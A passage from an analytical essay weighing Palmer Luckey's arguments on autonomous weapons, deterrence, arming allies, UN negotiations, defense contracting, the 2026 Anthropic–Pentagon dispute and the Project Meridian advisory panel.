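Luckey told CBS that autonomy puts far fewer American lives at risk, which is plainly good for the people who would otherwise be in the aircraft. But his D-Day remark implies that the prospect of casualties now keeps Americans out of wars, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove some of that restraint. Gizmodo countered him with a 2010 essay by Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired army colonel, who wrote that belief in military power almost inevitably tempts governments to use it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a United Nations resolution that lists a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

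Experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of national-security professionals play through the same crisis, in which an enemy shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less. He argues that drones make governments readier to start military operations but less likely to escalate them. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

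Amy Zegart, another political scientist, asked whether a threat still frightens anyone when the attacker risks so little by carrying it out. Scholars had long assumed that a country shows its resolve by risking lives. In *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), she reported a survey of 259 foreign military officers, whose answers suggested that drones can make a threat more believable because a country can keep using them for years. That supports Luckey's argument, since he worries that Americans will not sustain a long war. But she and Lin-Greenberg both studied drones that people fly by remote control.

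*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines how autonomy affects deterrence. In their war game, the United States and its allies in East Asia faced China and North Korea, with autonomous weapons in wide use. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended, the kind of accident that Kissinger feared. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One game is weak evidence, since its results depend on how the designers imagined the machines.

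Luckey's second Taiwan scenario includes drones that intercept missiles within seconds and AI fighters that react faster than any human could. Shooting down incoming missiles that quickly is unlikely to widen a war, but attacking ships and aircraft that quickly could, because a false alarm might start a battle before either government had time to telephone the other. Commanders could automate the interceptors and keep people in charge of the strikes, though this would make the strikes slower.

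### Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine offers the best evidence for the porcupine strategy. Cheap drones have helped it hold off a larger army, and uncrewed boats helped drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea, although Ukraine had hardly any navy. But Russia has used cheap drones too, sometimes sending hundreds against Ukrainian cities in one night. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on trucks and used them to attack bomber bases far from the front. An aggressor could start a war with a similar attack, perhaps on the drones that Luckey wants to park around Taiwan. Most of Ukraine's drones arrived after the invasion, so they are stronger evidence that drones help a country survive an attack than that drones prevent one.

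In the 2026 Iran war, the side with the better AI attacked first. Luckey told SpyCast that AI gave the United States an enormous advantage, because its forces found and struck targets much faster than Iran expected. This is evidence that the technology works, but poor evidence that it prevents wars. At Pepperdine he had said that a weaker country, knowing it will lose, usually gives the stronger one what it wants. Iran was clearly weaker but did not give in before the attack. An opinion piece in Common Dreams similarly points out that the United States lost in Iraq and Afghanistan to far poorer and less advanced opponents.

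The war did support his warning about stockpiles. He said in May that American forces had just depleted their munitions stocks. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, called the military supply chain dangerously unprepared (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the ‘new normal’*). Both men have a financial interest in warning of a shortage because they sell replacement weapons, but the Taiwan war game had pointed to the same shortage three years earlier.

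### The risks of arming allies

Luckey himself raised one objection to the United States acting as a gun store for other countries. He told Robinson that perhaps it should keep tight control of its weapons and not sell them to the Japanese and the Germans: "Look at how it went last time." He called this a reasonable critique, but replied that Americans no longer have the political will to fight another large ground war on someone else's behalf, so the country has to take a different approach.

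The reply explains why the United States might accept the risk but does not reduce it. When a government changes, its weapons can pass to new owners. Luckey cites Afghanistan as proof that outsiders cannot fight for people who won't fight for themselves, but it also shows how being a gun store can go wrong. When the Afghan government fell in 2021, it had about $7 billion worth of American-supplied equipment, and the Taliban took much of it. They could do little with the aircraft because they had few pilots. A captured weapon that flies itself would be more useful to them, unless its maker had built in a way to lock it.

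### The "shadow campaign" at the United Nations

At Pepperdine Luckey also said that many of America's adversaries were waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into not using AI in weapons. UN votes held before he spoke don't fit this claim. Austria and a group of 43 states introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In committee, 164 states voted for it, including the United States, while China abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The five votes against came from Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, Computer Weekly reported. The full Assembly then passed it by 152 votes to 4, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024).

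Support has stayed high since then. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Russia again opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In November 2025 the committee approved a third by 156 to 5, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting no. The following year's resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

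If Russia wanted to trick the West into giving up AI weapons, it would have had good reason to vote for these resolutions. Secret lobbying is still possible, but Gizmodo's account of the talk includes no evidence of it. China fits Luckey's description somewhat better. Since 2018 it has said it favors a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, while building up its own military AI. But it defines those weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing, and Western armies would give up very little by agreeing to it.

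The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). At a conference in Geneva in November, Guterres urged governments to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate such an agreement by 2028.

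Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries gradually weakened the text at a UN conference until, early on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for developing the rules, and CNA's article of the same title (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open whether they will be legally binding. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as the countries that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997, but probably without the largest military powers.

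## Why technology companies should build weapons, and who decides their use

Luckey's third argument is that engineers should be willing to build weapons and that their employers should let elected governments decide how to use those weapons. He has made the first point since Anduril's early years. He pressed the second in 2026, after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over what the military could do with Anthropic's models.

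### The "national divorce"

Luckey told the Hoover Institution audience that in the early 2010s the technology industry and the people responsible for national security were going through a "national divorce". He said that Silicon Valley had started with Defense Department projects and that America's most inventive engineers had always worked on military problems. By then, he said, they were working on advertising and entertainment, for companies that talked about everyone's right to an identity but ignored Taiwan's right to one. He remembered a pirate flag and an Instagram flag on Facebook's campus, but no American flag.

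His main example is Google. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees protested that the work could lead to autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Google decided to leave Maven. Luckey told the New York Post that this way of thinking would have given Silicon Valley executives "more foreign policy power than the president", as Angelo reported.

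Maven's history suggests that the executives had less power than that. Google's employees changed who built the software but did not stop the project. Other companies, chiefly the software firm Palantir, took over the work, and it grew into the Maven Smart System that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

That outcome fits Luckey's 2022 argument that when principled engineers refuse military work, less principled people do it. He is right that somebody else will usually take the government's money. But the same reasoning would excuse joining any project that would happen anyway, so an engineer can't use it to decide which ones to avoid. It works best for someone who expects to make the weapon safer from the inside and could still resign if that failed.

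Luckey also exaggerates how new and how complete the split between technology companies and the military was. Stanford University cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute in 1970 after students protested against its military research. In 2018, the year Google left Maven, Microsoft signed a contract to make headsets for American soldiers, a program that Anduril took over in 2025.

At Pepperdine in 2024 Luckey gave a blunter reason for building weapons. He said societies have always needed a "warrior class" that is keen to use violence for good ends, along with people like himself who lose no sleep over making the tools. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 argument, in which he appealed to engineers with scruples. Somebody has to decide that a weapon isn't ready, and an engineer who worries about it seems better suited to that job than one who doesn't.

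By then technology companies were already returning to military work. OpenAI agreed in December 2024 to work with Anduril on defenses against drones, and two months later Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In May 2025 Anduril and Meta, formerly Facebook, announced plans to develop soldiers' headsets together, eight years after Facebook fired Luckey. He said he was glad to be working with Meta again. He still tells the story about the flags, but he now describes the divorce in the past tense. In 2026 he most sharply criticized a company that had agreed to work with the military but wanted to set conditions.

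### Cost-plus contracts and Anduril's alternative

Luckey also has an economic reason for wanting technology companies to build weapons. He says that as a teenager in the Army-funded laboratory, he noticed that nobody was trying to halve the price of anything. He blames cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a company's costs plus a profit.

Suppose a company proposes a missile that will cost $100 million to develop, and the government agrees to pay that cost plus 6 percent. The company earns $6 million. If its engineers find a design that costs only $50 million, the company earns $3 million and taxpayers save $53 million.

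Luckey compares cost-plus contracting to a home renovation in which the builder pads the invoice to collect a bigger percentage. American law forbids federal contracts that set profit as a percentage of actual costs. Officials normally fix the profit in dollars at the start, based on the expected cost, so a company promised $6 million in profit still earns $6 million if it overspends by $20 million. But the government pays the extra $20 million, and the company can use the higher cost to justify a higher estimate next time. The company therefore has little reason to economize, and it still gains by proposing an expensive design.

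Governments accept this because nobody knows what an entirely new weapon will cost. In 2011, Boeing agreed to develop a tanker aircraft, the KC-46, under a fixed-price contract and has lost more than $7 billion on it. Anduril, which Luckey calls a "defense product company", deliberately takes on that kind of risk by paying for development itself, so investors rather than taxpayers lose money if a product fails.

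Luckey told Robinson that Anduril's most mature products sell for a tenth of what competitors charge and still earn a profit margin of about 40 percent. He added that Anduril's profits are higher than its competitors' in dollars as well as in percentage terms. His own numbers don't support that for a single item. Anduril would keep $400,000 on a $1 million product, while a rival charging $10 million and earning 6 percent on its costs would keep about $566,000. Anduril could still earn more in total by selling many more units. Luckey also said the company puts all of its revenue into research and development, compared with 1 to 3 percent at other defense companies. He presumably meant all of its profit, since with a 40 percent margin, costs take up the other 60 percent of revenue.

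The government should care about the price more than the margin, and a product at a tenth of the usual price would be a bargain even with a 40 percent margin. The danger comes later, once an army's drones, radars and headsets all run on Lattice, because replacing it will be expensive and Anduril could charge more.

Fury is Luckey's main example of the model. He says Anduril spent $900 million of its own money on the aircraft and its factory, but the company is privately owned, so no public accounts confirm the figure. The reported 556 days from contract to first flight roughly match the public dates. The Air Force announced its choice of Anduril on 24 April 2024, and Fury first flew on 31 October 2025, 555 days later. That is quick for a fighter program, but Anduril already had the design, which it acquired in 2023 when it bought a small company called Blue Force Technologies. General Atomics,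 which the Air Force chose on the same day, flew its competing aircraft about two months before Fury, also with the help of an earlier design.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which operate without human oversight. The talks failed in February 2026. President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves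 for foreign firms such as China's Huawei. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI made deals with the Pentagon at about the same time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he did not call them wrong in principle. He objected that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them, so selling Claude for that purpose would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law lagged behind the technology. Government agencies can legally buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and AI can combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military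 decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Amodei's point about reliability is like a tire manufacturer's refusal to certify its tires for 200 miles an hour, which limits what the company will vouch for without telling the driver where to go. Luckey accepts much of the technical premise, since he too thinks language models behave unpredictably. He can agree that Claude should not choose targets and still think the Pentagon should decide whether it does. The surveillance limit is harder to present as product safety, because Claude might do surveillance very well. Anthropic would also be refusing something that Congress has so far allowed.

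Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

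### The "corporatocracy" argument

Luckey took the Pentagon's side, first in the New York Post and then at greater length on SpyCast. He argues that officers answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, and that courts-martial can punish anyone who breaks the laws that elected politicians pass. In his view, if a company can forbid some kinds of operation and switch off its product when the military disobeys, an unelected executive has a power that even presidents have not had. He thinks arguing about the particular limits misses this problem, because someone would still have to define words like "target" and "civilian".

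He also expects more companies to set limits. Anthropic has two, he said, so OpenAI might have three, Google one and Microsoft another, and the government would have to satisfy all of them before it could act. Foreign leaders might then dismiss an American threat because they had already "spoken with Dario and Sergey" (Sergey Brin co-founded Google). Luckey calls the result a "corporatocracy". His advice to a company with such principles is "don't work with the military".

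What Luckey fears resembles a real case from 2022, in which one businessman decided whether another country's navy could use his network in an attack. Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to the waters around Sevastopol, in Crimea, so that it could attack Russia's fleet there. Musk refused, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war.

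Musk could do this because he controlled a live service. A limit in a contract gives a company less control. The government reads it before signing and can reject it. If the military later breaks it, the company can sue or end the contract, but the military can still fly the planes. Anthropic said in court that it could not switch Claude off inside the Pentagon's systems. The appeals court worried instead that Anthropic might train a new version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that officers would find out at a bad moment. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by testing each version before installing it and keeping the old one available.

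Ingber raised a simpler objection, that the Pentagon could just stop buying from Anthropic without giving it a label that puts it in the same category as Huawei. Luckey said he "super" disagreed, but then explained why a company with such principles should stay away from the military. That justifies ending the contract, but not the label, which also stops other defense contractors from using Claude in their own Pentagon work.

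Changing suppliers does take time. American forces were still using Claude in the war against Iran, which began within days of the break. Until then Claude had been the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a sudden withdrawal could have caused problems. Having several suppliers is the remedy, and it also weakens Luckey's warning about companies' limits adding up. If any of four models can do a job, the Pentagon needs only one of the four companies to agree, and the limits add up only when an operation depends on all four.

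Luckey's advice to stay away from the military also seems to conflict with his own reasoning. An executive who refuses to sell the military anything denies it more than one who refuses two uses, so by Luckey's reasoning the complete refusal should be the greater threat to democracy. He came close to saying so about Google in March, yet in April he recommended complete refusal. Perhaps he thinks a complete refusal is clear, while a condition might cause trouble in the middle of a war. That would be a good reason to insist on precise terms before signing. Anthropic's rules on how customers may use Claude already applied when the Pentagon signed in 2025, and the Pentagon later asked for wider use.

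Anduril makes choices of this sort too, since the government cannot buy a weapon from the company if the company chose not to develop it. Executives therefore influence what an army can do, although, as Luckey would say, the government is still free to use whatever it does buy.

### What voters have decided

Luckey told the New York Post that these decisions should stay "in the hands of the people", but the people have decided very little about autonomous weapons. No federal statute governs when a weapon may choose its own targets. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change without a vote in Congress, although it must notify Congress of changes. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians but do not require a human in the loop. For autonomous weapons, "all lawful purposes" therefore comes close to meaning any purpose the Pentagon's own policy allows.

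A voter who wants a person to approve every attack can only choose between candidates who also differ on many other subjects. Luckey could reply that Congress is free to pass a law, and that its failure to do so doesn't authorize Amodei to set the rule himself. He would be right that nobody elected Amodei, but Anthropic's refusal binds only Anthropic and leaves Congress free to legislate. Luckey's argument would be much stronger if Congress debated and authorized weapons that attack without a person's approval, because a company that refused would then be resisting a decision made by voters' representatives.

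Courts are part of the same democratic system as elected leaders, and the California judge found that the government had broken the law by punishing a company for its criticism. A rule that suppliers must defer to elected leaders isn't enough to decide what suppliers should do when those leaders act illegally.

### Luckey's own influence

Luckey helps choose the leaders he wants companies to defer to. He gave $100,000 to Trump's first inauguration, in addition to the 2016 gift, and has helped host fundraisers for him. Fortune (2024) described him as an "ardent Trump backer" and reported that Trump's team had approached Stephens, Anduril's chairman, after the 2024 election. Such support is legal and doesn't show that Anduril owes its contracts to politics; the Biden administration chose Fury in 2024.

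Luckey's influence became more direct on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future weapons that Luckey leads with Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. They work under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. In December 2025, Michael had said he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*).

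Hegseth said the study would identify the "capabilities we must master" rather than produce new strategies or policies. Knowing which capabilities the Pentagon wants is valuable to a company that sells them. The Pentagon said the study would run "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier" (the space between Earth and the moon), according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Returns to Co-Lead Pentagon's Project Meridian on Future Warfare* (2026). Anduril has a line of products for underground warfare, and Musk's SpaceX launches the military's satellites. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, noted that both companies could gain from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

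On 2 November three watchdog groups sued: Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). They argue that Meridian is a federal advisory committee, which by law needs a charter, public notice, open meetings and a balanced membership. Their complaint, as summarized in the Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), alleges that Meridian had already met at least twice without satisfying these requirements.

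Before the suit, the Pentagon had told NPR that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. POGO's Scott Amey replied that the Pentagon was trying to present the study as "some kind of contractor-like service", which is not how Hegseth's memo describes it, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026). The Pentagon did not tell NPR whether Luckey and Musk are contractors or special government employees. If they are employees, even temporary ones, a criminal law bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances. Anduril did not answer NPR's questions about conflicts. The groups have since asked the court to halt the panel and preserve its records before it finishes its recommendations, according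 to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026).

The Pentagon has good reason to ask weapons makers what they can build, since few people know more about it. It can do so within the advisory-committee law. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, spent four years leading the Defense Innovation Board, which had a charter and held public meetings. *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the watchdogs who sued also object to industry executives shaping military priorities at all. Their objection goes too far if it would rule out executives' advice, but as leaders of the study, Luckey and Musk have more influence than witnesses would.

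Luckey explained the danger himself at Hoover, where he said that no private company should be left to develop bioweapons and the defenses against them without supervision. Such a company would profit if an outbreak frightened the government, and "someone is gonna follow the incentive". A weapons maker who forecasts future wars has a much milder version of the same incentive, since he profits if the government expects wars that require his products. The study is due on 28 January 2027, as a public report with a classified annex. Anyone will be able to compare the public recommendations with what Anduril sells, but doing the same for the annex will require a security clearance.
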